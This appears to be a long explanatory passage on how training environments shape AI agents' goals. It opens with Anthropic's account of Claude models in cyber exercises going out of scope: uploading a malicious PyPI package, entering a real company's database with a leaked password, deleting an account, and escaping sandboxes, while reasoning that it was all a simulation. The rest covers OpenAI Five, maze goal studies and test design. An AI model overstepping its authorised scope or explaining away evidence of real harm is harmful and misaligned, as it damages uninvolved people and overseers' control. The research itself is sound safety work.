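| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not quit | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |

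Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account. In all four incidents the models kept working toward the flag, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal or tried to hide what they had done.

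Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is weak evidence that the behavior is rare, because most of those runs presumably had no live connection that the model could misuse. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is better evidence of how often it happens. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access for its own security test, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

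### How the models read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run and saw many signs that it was the real internet. At one point it wrote that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not acceptable. It then returned to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

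This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies saw each output without the rest of the transcript, so they didn't see the statement in the prompt that there was no internet access. A model that trusted that statement had some reason to read the same output differently.

The change in the model's answers is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though evidence that its actions might affect real systems had been accumulating. When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

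The internal research model took the question more seriously. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It took 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign that the internet was real, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time took 66% that way. Much later, it came across the name of a company it recognized, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack.

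Opus 4.7 did not need to believe it was in a simulation to carry out the attack. When asked during the attack whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to be there. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, which it had not asked itself, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

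### Rerunning a decision with edited evidence

A transcript shows what a model did and wrote, but not which information led it to act that way. To find out, Anthropic used resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. When a rerun took several steps, another Claude model made up the tools' replies. The researchers then compared how often the model took the harmful action with and without the edit.

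The Mythos 5 reruns started just before the model committed to uploading the package. When the signs of a real internet were stronger, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, reliably stopped the upload. Even then, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

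Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of edit, one saying that access was forbidden. In unedited reruns, it accessed the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%), as one would expect of a model that already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

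The reruns suggest that the research model's decision to stop was lucky. In reruns that started from the point where it had originally recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always did so when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

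Even at a rate of 5.5%, the model might eventually have stopped the attack. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has explained away one warning may well explain away the next in the same way. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

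Two further experiments examined how strongly the task itself drew the models to continue. In one, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. In the other, they told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It now quit within four steps every time its target went down.

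All these reruns began partway through a run, where the model could see its own earlier actions. They are good evidence about what could have made a model change its behavior at that point, but weaker evidence about how it would have behaved from a fresh start.

### Why Anthropic revised its July account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they called what they found a simulation in their written reasoning. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which also seemed encouraging.

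By September both arguments looked weaker. In the reruns, the newest model usually didn't stop, and Mythos 5 went ahead whether or not it wrote that its target might be real. Anthropic now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Tools that interpret the network's internal activity gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive.

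Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

### Would newer models do the same?

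To test more models from a fresh start, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor ran each exercise and simulated the outside world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

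That is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on most earlier models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, and all seven models tested besides Mythos 5 scored between 12% and 39%. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady trend.

Anthropic advises caution about the absolute figures because the auditor tried to draw out bad behavior, and nobody knows how often a real user would give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also written that something about the situation was fake, and in these exercises it was right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

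A second set of exercises, by AISI, shows how much the figures depend on the setup. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. This measure is narrower than Anthropic's, which also counted steps such as faking an identity. Mythos 5 ranks the same on both measures, but the newer models look far safer on this one. Some of the difference between them and Mythos 5 may be because they suspected a test more often.

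### What the training records show

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In these episodes, a model recognized a constraint and then argued its way past it. Mythos 5 most often reasoned that the tests would not check. Its overall rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late, while the rate stayed roughly flat for three of the other four models. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the rate should have risen.

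The excuse from the PyPI incident, that the setting was only a simulation, appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In most of these, the model was operating a mock website or application, and some of the tasks were broken, so the intended solution was unavailable. The model then tried alternatives such as making up data, guessing passwords and paying with a colleague's card, and wrote that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments.

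The clearest evidence concerns what Anthropic calls alignment environments, which it left out of Mythos 5's training. Some of these environments make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments and one without. It released the second because staff found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made a model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

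A later experiment supports that view. Starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, the researchers trained a copy with a larger set of alignment environments. They then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released about 4.1, and the copy about 2.8. The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the environments, because the released version had also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be slower to check what it is allowed to do.

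### Sandbox habits, recklessness or a misleading prompt

One explanation is that if harm inside a sandbox never reduces reward, training can't distinguish a model that would avoid harming real systems from one that ignores consequences everywhere. The same problem arises when a filter blocks every attempt to delete a file. Anthropic also suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations.

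Such a history could justify some initial doubt. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 environments a model has met were simulated, and that it then sees evidence 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds are still about 10 to 1 in favor of a simulation. After a second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence, they are about 10 to 1 against. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that past experience of sandboxes doesn't justify a model's continuing to believe it was in a simulation through nearly 1,900 actions.

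The training records only modestly support this explanation. In the families of tasks where the sandbox excuse occurred, its rate fell from 0.65% to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training. Opus 5 finished training at a higher rate than Mythos 5, 0.21%, yet behaved much better in the replications. These counts include only cases where a model wrote the excuse down, so they would miss a model that had stopped considering consequences. The explanation also fits some incidents better than others, since Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and the early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated.

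General recklessness would explain more of the cases. It would also explain why evidence of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than how it acted, and it fits the results of another set of simulated tasks. Those tasks involved software engineering and other ordinary technical work, and a model could not finish them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason for these differences but has not confirmed it.

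But the models were willing to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a flaw in the testing software prevented it. The research model quit readily once it had a way to do so. The models seem to have lacked a habit of stopping when they were given no way to quit, which the alignment environments let models practice. Training tasks that can always be completed are also a simplification, and this one may have mattered more than the sandbox. That is an inference from one experiment with one model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

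The misleading prompt clearly contributed, because all four incidents began with a false statement about the network that gave the models a reason to discount what they saw. But it can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 recognized that the statement was false and attacked anyway. In the AISI incident, the testers had granted internet access on purpose, so a false claim about the connection presumably played no part. Anthropic also stated the scope in its replications.

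Järviniemi and colleagues tested the effect of better information. They resumed the AISI run from a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 reruns.

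In that last result, an instruction achieved much more than a set of facts. This agrees with advice Anthropic had given its testing partners in August, which was to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction applies whether or not the connection is live, whereas a claim may turn out to be false, and the model then has to decide what that implies.

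A model can still stop following instructions, as happened within three steps of the scope reminder, so Anthropic also asks its partners to monitor runs as they happen and to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it failed to get the flag from its assigned target or could no longer reach that target.

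## Does later training in the full environment undo the effect?

Developers often plan to lift a simplification partway through training and let the agent adjust. If a habit lowers the agent's reward in the full environment, further training ought to remove it. To test this, researchers need to compare an agent that trained with the simplification to one that never did. OpenAI came close to this comparison in 2019, when it retrained its Dota 2 system from scratch in the finished version of the environment.

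### Surgery on a trained network

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers kept adding to the game. New items and observations changed the number of inputs and outputs the network needed, and training a new network each time would have cost too much. Berner and colleagues instead used what they call "surgery", in which they altered the network's inputs, outputs or size without changing its behavior, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, or about once every two weeks.

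Adding an observation is the simplest case. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its inputs $x$ by a grid of weights $W$. The developers attach the new inputs with weights of zero:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The result is unchanged, so the agent plays as it did before. If the new information turns out to be useful, training changes the zero weights. This exact method failed when the team doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because the memory feeds back into itself and zeros would have left all the new units identical forever. The team instead used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

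Surgery preserves bad habits along with good ones. Right after the developers lift a restriction, the agent still has every disposition it learned under it, and only later training can change that. Surgery was also bad at removing things. The network kept receiving obsolete observations, which the developers fixed at constant values. The 128 parameters that improved Five's play when a team member set them to zero were a leftover of this kind. They came from a brief early experiment in which the heroes played some games more selfishly than others, and later training never corrected them.

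### Handing over buyback

Even when surgery works perfectly, a new action can disrupt an agent. Until December 2018, a script decided when Five's dead heroes used buyback to return to the game. When the developers first gave this decision to the network, it made worse choices than the script had. Allies and enemies now misused buyback in every training game, so the agent began to adapt its entire strategy to such games, and its skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered, but only by repeating a lot of expensive training.

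The developers solved the problem by slowly raising the share of training games that used the new version of buyback from 0% to 100%. If the agent's skill rating dropped, they went back and tried a slower increase. Most games still rewarded the old strategy during the transition, so the agent could practice the new version without having to relearn everything else.

New versions of Dota 2 needed less care, because the old policy usually played them well enough to adapt after a direct switch. The team made one such switch eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

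This procedure protects skill, which was all the developers monitored. They based the rating on games against a fixed set of reference agents, so they would not have noticed a habit that didn't lose games against those agents.

### Rerun

Starting in May 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, for about two months. Rerun trained in the final environment, with the final network design, from its first game. It used about a fifth of Five's computing power and won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas Five had leveled off at a lower skill level.

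If later training always erased the effects of earlier training, Five should have been at least as good, since it had trained for much longer. Something in its history seems to have held it back, possibly habits from the restricted game. Five trained with the extra couriers for only the first seven weeks, so any habit it learned from them would have had to last through about eight months of play without them.

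Another possible explanation is loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time on changing data loses some of its ability to learn anything new. That could happen even if the early game had been as complex as the final one. The difference could also come from the learning algorithm's settings. Five's developers experimented with these settings during the run and reversed some of the changes, while Rerun followed a simpler schedule based on what they had learned. Five started with half as much memory as Rerun, and by the end it was making smaller updates and looking 14 minutes ahead, compared with 6 for Rerun.

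Rerun therefore suggests that early training can do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that the restrictions caused it. The team could have tested this by training another agent with Rerun's settings and imposing the old restrictions only for the first few weeks.

The comparison also measures strength and is only weak evidence about goals. There is one hint that the two agents assessed the game similarly. Both networks could estimate their chance of winning from any position, and when the researchers replayed the first match against the world champions, Rerun's estimates grew closer to Five's as its training progressed. Their different training histories, with no games in common, had not led them to very different assessments of which positions were good.

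Berner and colleagues concluded that developers who have the final environment at the outset have no reason to start with a different one. OpenAI didn't have it, and the team roughly estimated that restarting training after every major surgery would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

### An item that was better added late

Starting in the full game also had a drawback. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and heroes on either team can pick it up. The researchers added it to OpenAI Five's training in November 2018, five months in, without any trouble. When they included it from the start in Rerun, the agents' reward and skill rating both fell as they began to use it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents kept improving.

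Berner and colleagues suspect that the cause was a setting called team spirit, which controls how much each hero is rewarded for the team's results instead of its own. Five's team spirit was at the maximum of 1 by the time it received the item, while Rerun's began at 0.3 and never went above 0.8. An item that can suddenly change hands may make rewards vary so widely that the network can't learn to predict them.

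If they are right, adding the item late helped only because the setting had changed by then. A developer might have got the same benefit by starting with a higher team spirit, although Berner and colleagues found that low values worked best at the beginning. In either case, including the item early on did visible harm, while leaving it out did not.

### Mazes with a first goal and a second

Brown and Young studied more systematically what survives from early training, using maze agents that showed fairly consistent preferences between colored shapes. They trained 12 agents on a single target each, then trained copies of them on a second target, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its target and −0.1 for every other step. The study covered 298 agents in total, including a further set that trained with unrewarded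 objects in the maze.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after training on a second object. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Early training could also block later learning. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it cared much less about crosses than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone.

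Brown and Young built a small mathematical model that reproduces these effects. It gives every feature a score and adds the scores for an object's color and shape to get the object's value, $v$. Training on a target raises $v$ until it reaches a fixed level, $V$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the color and the shape each gain half of what is missing:

$$\Delta = \frac{V - v}{2}$$

With $V = 2$ and all scores starting at zero, the model gives these results:

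| Training targets | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent already favors red when the second stage begins, so it needs to learn less about crosses to reach its new target reliably. The order of the stages matters here because the targets share a color. Similarly, the real agents showed strong order effects only when their two targets had something in common.

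In the full model, some features can be learned faster than others. Shapes generally had more influence than colors, and crosses had the most. Black had the least influence, presumably because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young tested which parts of an agent's history mattered by giving different versions of the model different information. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred for 79.0% of pairs. A version given both targets but not their order was right for 78.6%, and one given only the last target was right for 71.7%. The full set of targets therefore predicted an agent's preferences better than the last target alone, while their order added little on average. A model fitted only to agents trained on one target also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two reasonably well.

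The last row of the table shows why the old preferences survived. The second-stage mazes contained nothing blue and no diamonds, so preferring them never reduced the agent's reward. If the old target had been present but unrewarded, the model's equations imply that training would have lowered the value the agent placed on it, and faster the more often the agent went to it by mistake.

In this experiment, Brown and Young changed the target between stages, whereas a developer who removes a simplification usually keeps the reward and adds new situations. The same reasoning should still apply. The full environment can correct a preference only if it includes situations where acting on that preference loses reward.

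A good score after the target changes doesn't show that later training has undone the effect. Many of Brown and Young's agents did worse at first but recovered quickly. Some didn't get worse at all, because the new target had a feature they already preferred.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Sometimes the full environment contains the right situations, but they are too rare to have much effect. More training can help, but it does not always make up for their rarity. In the maze where cheese usually sat on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese and the dish in different places in 0.1% of training levels. After 200 million steps, agents still went to the dish, but with further training they gradually learned to go to the cheese. When such levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps did not match the results that most of the researchers' alternative methods achieved in 200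 million.

Those methods choose training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on it. Ordinary training maximizes the average return. Minimax regret training minimizes the policy's worst regret on any level.

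If the coin at the fork is on the left in 2% of levels, an agent that always turns right can pass ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.02, but its regret on a left-hand level is 1. Under minimax regret with the same tolerance, the agent has to find the coin at least 98% of the time on left-hand levels, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level.

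In practice, an algorithm has to search for high-regret levels while the agent is still learning. The simpler of the two methods in the experiments works like this:

1. Generate a batch of random levels and let the agent play them without learning from them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each level, and keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. On other turns, draw levels from the store, train the agent on them and update the estimates.

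An agent that has learned to go to the corner does well whenever the cheese is there, so its regret is high only on the few levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The algorithm keeps those levels in the store without anyone having to specify the wrong goal, and the agent sees them much more often than it would by chance. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on those levels falls and other levels replace them.

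The second method, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used for training, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the new version if the agent's regret on it is high. It can then make many useful levels from one.

Ordinary training in the corner maze needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese outside the corner, but all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for every level, it succeeded in all three of their mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

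### Where regret goes wrong

Developers seldom know the best possible score on a level, so they have to estimate it. The practical version of the method used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. This worked badly in the maze with keys and chests, where the informative levels had many keys and few chests, and an agent was unlikely to score well on them by luck. If the agent had never done well on a level, its highest score was low, so the estimated regret was low too, and the algorithm discarded a level it should have kept. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

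The problem may grow with scale. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse in larger environments. They propose another estimate, which outperformed the existing ones in their tests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels without using regret, favoring those the agent sometimes solves. This is a sensible way to build skill, but it might miss a wrong goal. An agent that always turns right never finds a coin on the left, so the method would treat those levels as too hard to practice.

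Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest doesn't work either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze, and for most training mixtures about 80% of the stored levels were impossible because walls separated the mouse from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible score on an impossible level is zero, so the agent's regret there is zero.

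Every version of the method also depends on which levels the software can produce. When every training level had the cheese in the corner, the standard methods had no other kind of level to find. A version of ACCEL solved the problem, but only because the researchers had let its random changes move the cheese. The reward also has to be right in rare situations, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Training took up to twice as long, at about 80 minutes per agent instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes, and some agents still ignored cheese in certain positions.

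### Randomizing everything one can think of

Domain randomization, the random variation that helped make OpenAI Five robust, is simpler and much more common. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* treats it as a special case of choosing levels, in which every level gets the same priority. Domain randomization was also the "ordinary training" in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

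Varying the simulation during training often works well for physical differences. *GzDRL* (2026) describes two agents trained to balance a pole with a simulated drone. One trained with fixed physics, and the other trained with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The second agent scored slightly lower in training (398 versus 428) but averaged 643 over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, compared with 440 for the first. Scores differed widely between episodes, and the test varied the same properties as the training, so it doesn't show how either agent would handle other kinds of change.

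Randomization that makes an agent cope with very different physics may also teach it to be cautious everywhere, even on a robot that behaves exactly as its designers expected. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this a tradeoff between robustness and precision, and warns that implausible combinations of settings can teach an agent to ignore things that matter. A humanoid robot in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) shows the tradeoff. Its average error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 meters per second after training with narrow randomization ranges, 0.20 with moderate ones and 0.27 with wide ones.

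The more serious limitation is that developers can only randomize what they think of. The original CoinRun training levels, for example, had varied layouts but always put the coin at the end. Domain randomization can also fail when the simulators are close to reality. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example where an agent must keep, say, the damage it causes below a limit. Even if all the simulators are arbitrarily close to the real environment, every policy that standard domain randomization produces exceeds the limit there. Training favors the more rewarding of two actions, and the simulators slightly underestimate the damage that action causes.

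Regret-based training would not have found the missing coin positions in CoinRun, because it too can only use levels that the game generates. But with this method, a developer who includes the right kind of variation doesn't have to guess how much of it the agent needs.

### Early, gradually or late

The case for lifting a simplification early rests partly on Rerun and on the persistence of first goals in Brown and Young's mazes. Robotics adds some support. *Physical AI* (2026) reports a study of robots learning to push objects, in which mixing simulated and real data throughout training worked better than training in simulation first and fine-tuning on real data afterward. Fine-tuning the robots further after mixed training did not consistently help.

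Removing all the simplifications at once can fail if the agent is too weak to benefit. Language-model agents trained with the most difficult simulated users from the beginning ended up worse than they started, and OpenAI Five's early agents learned to avoid a full-strength Roshan. Developers can avoid this problem by including an easy version of a difficult feature instead of leaving it out, as OpenAI did when it randomized Roshan's health.

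A gradual schedule is a compromise, and developers can tie its pace to the agent's progress. In automatic domain randomization, the software widens the range of each setting whenever the agent performs well enough within the current range. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. OpenAI handled buyback similarly, using the skill rating to set the pace. Both schedules depend on a measure of performance, so neither would slow down for an agent that performs well for the wrong reason.

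Removing a simplification late is the riskiest choice for an agent's goals, but it isn't always harmful. It worked for Divine Rapier and for new versions of Dota 2. It is most likely to fail when the agent has stopped trying the alternatives, or when situations that would expose a wrong goal are rare in the full environment. In those cases, even a long period of further training may not correct the goal.

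These conclusions draw on studies that measured different things. Most of the robotics and Dota 2 results concern skill, while the maze studies that measured goals either changed the target or kept the mixture of levels fixed. None of these studies removed the same simplification early for one agent, gradually for another and late for a third, then compared what the agents pursued. That experiment would not need much computing time, since ordinary training of an agent in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes takes about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor.

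## How can developers check what a simplification has taught?

Since later training can leave an unintended goal in place, developers need a way to find out what an agent is pursuing. Past experiments suggest six steps:

1. List every difference between the training environment and the one where the agent will work.
2. For each difference, write down the unintended goals and habits that would have earned the same reward in training.
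3. Build situations where those goals and the intended one lead to different behavior.
4. Lift one simplification at a time and run the agent without further training.
5. Score the agent's skill and its goal separately.
6. Lift simplifications in combination.

Researchers have already used parts of this procedure. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, Huang and Ontañón removed a single action mask, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted their maze agents' steps to tell a changed preference from a loss of skill. Writing down rival goals in advance, testing combinations and doing everything in this order is a proposal that builds on such work, not an established method.

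The four groups that Liu and colleagues use (observations, actions, transitions and reward) make a good checklist for listing the differences. A thorough list can be long. Besides the missing heroes and the scripts, Berner and colleagues mention that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of a picture of the screen. The agent saw all this information at once, whereas a human player has to click around to find it. However, it lacked a few small details that humans can see. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased comparisons with human players much, but that is a separate question from what it taught the agent.

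Language model developers publish some information of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data. But a review for broken tasks and exploitable graders can miss what a working environment leaves out.

Liu and colleagues also propose stress tests for language-model agents. A tester could add typos to a request, offer a decoy tool with the right name and an empty description, or make the first tool call fail. These tests mostly measure skill, because an agent that aims to help the user and one that aims only to satisfy the grader would both look for the right tool. Another proposed test comes closer to measuring goals. It offers two tools that do the same job at different prices, which helps distinguish an agent that aims only to finish the task from one that also aims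 to avoid wasting money.

### A submarine that never runs out of air

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. The air supply runs down at a steady rate, and the submarine explodes if it doesn't surface in time. If it surfaces with fewer than six divers, it loses one of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that includes a switch to keep Seaquest's air supply full. The paper did not report scores for that switch, so the audit described next is only a proposal.

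Suppose a developer trains an agent with unlimited air and no enemies, in episodes that stop before a normal tank would be empty. Those are three differences for the list. A fourth, which is easy to overlook, is that the agent has never seen a low air gauge, because the unlimited-air switch keeps the gauge on the screen full.

The agent is meant to collect divers and surface when its air runs low. In training, an agent that ignored air would have earned just as much. So would one that learned to avoid the surface unless it was carrying six divers, perhaps because it had lost divers there early on.

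To separate these possibilities, the developer could start the submarine a little below the surface with its air gauge low, a clear way up and a diver further down. An agent that learned the intended behavior goes up, while one that ignores air or avoids the surface goes down to the diver. To tell those last two apart, the developer could use a second situation in which the gauge is full, the submarine carries two divers, and the shortest route to a third runs along the surface. An agent that ignores air takes that route, and one that avoids the surface goes around.

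An agent that has never seen a low gauge might also become disoriented by the sight of one. The developer should therefore check whether it still steers sensibly, and then let it practice briefly with real air:

| What the agent learned | Steering with a low gauge | Low gauge, clear way up | Full gauge, short route along the surface | After brief practice with real air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ignore air | Normal | Goes down to the diver | Takes the short route | Soon learns to surface |
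| To avoid the surface | Normal | Goes down to the diver | Goes around | Still stays down |
| Nothing that works with a low gauge | Erratic | Wanders | Takes the short route | Has to relearn how to steer |

The entries are predictions, and a real agent's behavior could fall between two rows. The practice runs matter because an agent that had no chance to learn what the gauge means isn't necessarily pursuing a wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' condition, a little further tuning should be enough for the agent to do the intended task. Total points would be a poor substitute for these separate measurements, since an agent that collects divers expertly until it explodes could finish with the same score as one that drifts around for the whole episode.

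A developer who lifts one simplification at a time would miss the main problem in this case. With a limited air supply and short episodes, nothing goes wrong, because each episode ends before the tank is empty. Longer episodes with unlimited air look fine too. The submarine explodes only when the developer lifts both simplifications. Putting the enemies back could expose another failure, because an agent that surfaces reliably in an empty sea might delay surfacing when sharks are in the way. Three simplifications have only eight combinations, so the developer can test them all.

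### How many tests are enough?

With ten simplifications, testing every combination is much more work. Lifting each one alone takes 10 tests, lifting each pair takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45, and testing every subset takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, including lifting none and lifting all.

Developers can cover the pairs with only six settings by lifting several simplifications at once. The first setting leaves all ten simplifications in place. Each simplification is then lifted in three of the other five settings, with a different group of three for each one. There are exactly ten such groups. Any two groups overlap, so every pair of simplifications is both lifted in at least one setting. No two groups are identical, so each simplification in a pair is also lifted in at least one setting where the other stays in place.

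Each of the five settings lifts six simplifications together, so a developer who sees a failure has to restore them one by one to find the cause. The settings can also miss failures that occur only when three particular simplifications are lifted at once, because they don't cover every group of three.

Each setting needs many trials, because an agent that fails rarely will usually pass a short test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

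$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about 100 times daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Running many tests weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials for each of the 10 single tests and 45 pairs, or 16,500 in all, and the agent's true failure rate is 1% in every test. Each test then has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of the 55 tests shows none is about 94%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% in all 55 tests, the developer needs about 700 trials per test without a failure.

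The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the agent will face. The CoinRun agent could pass any number of trials with the coin at the end of the level, so ten trials with the coin somewhere else would reveal more about its goal than ten thousand of those.

### Making Atari games easier

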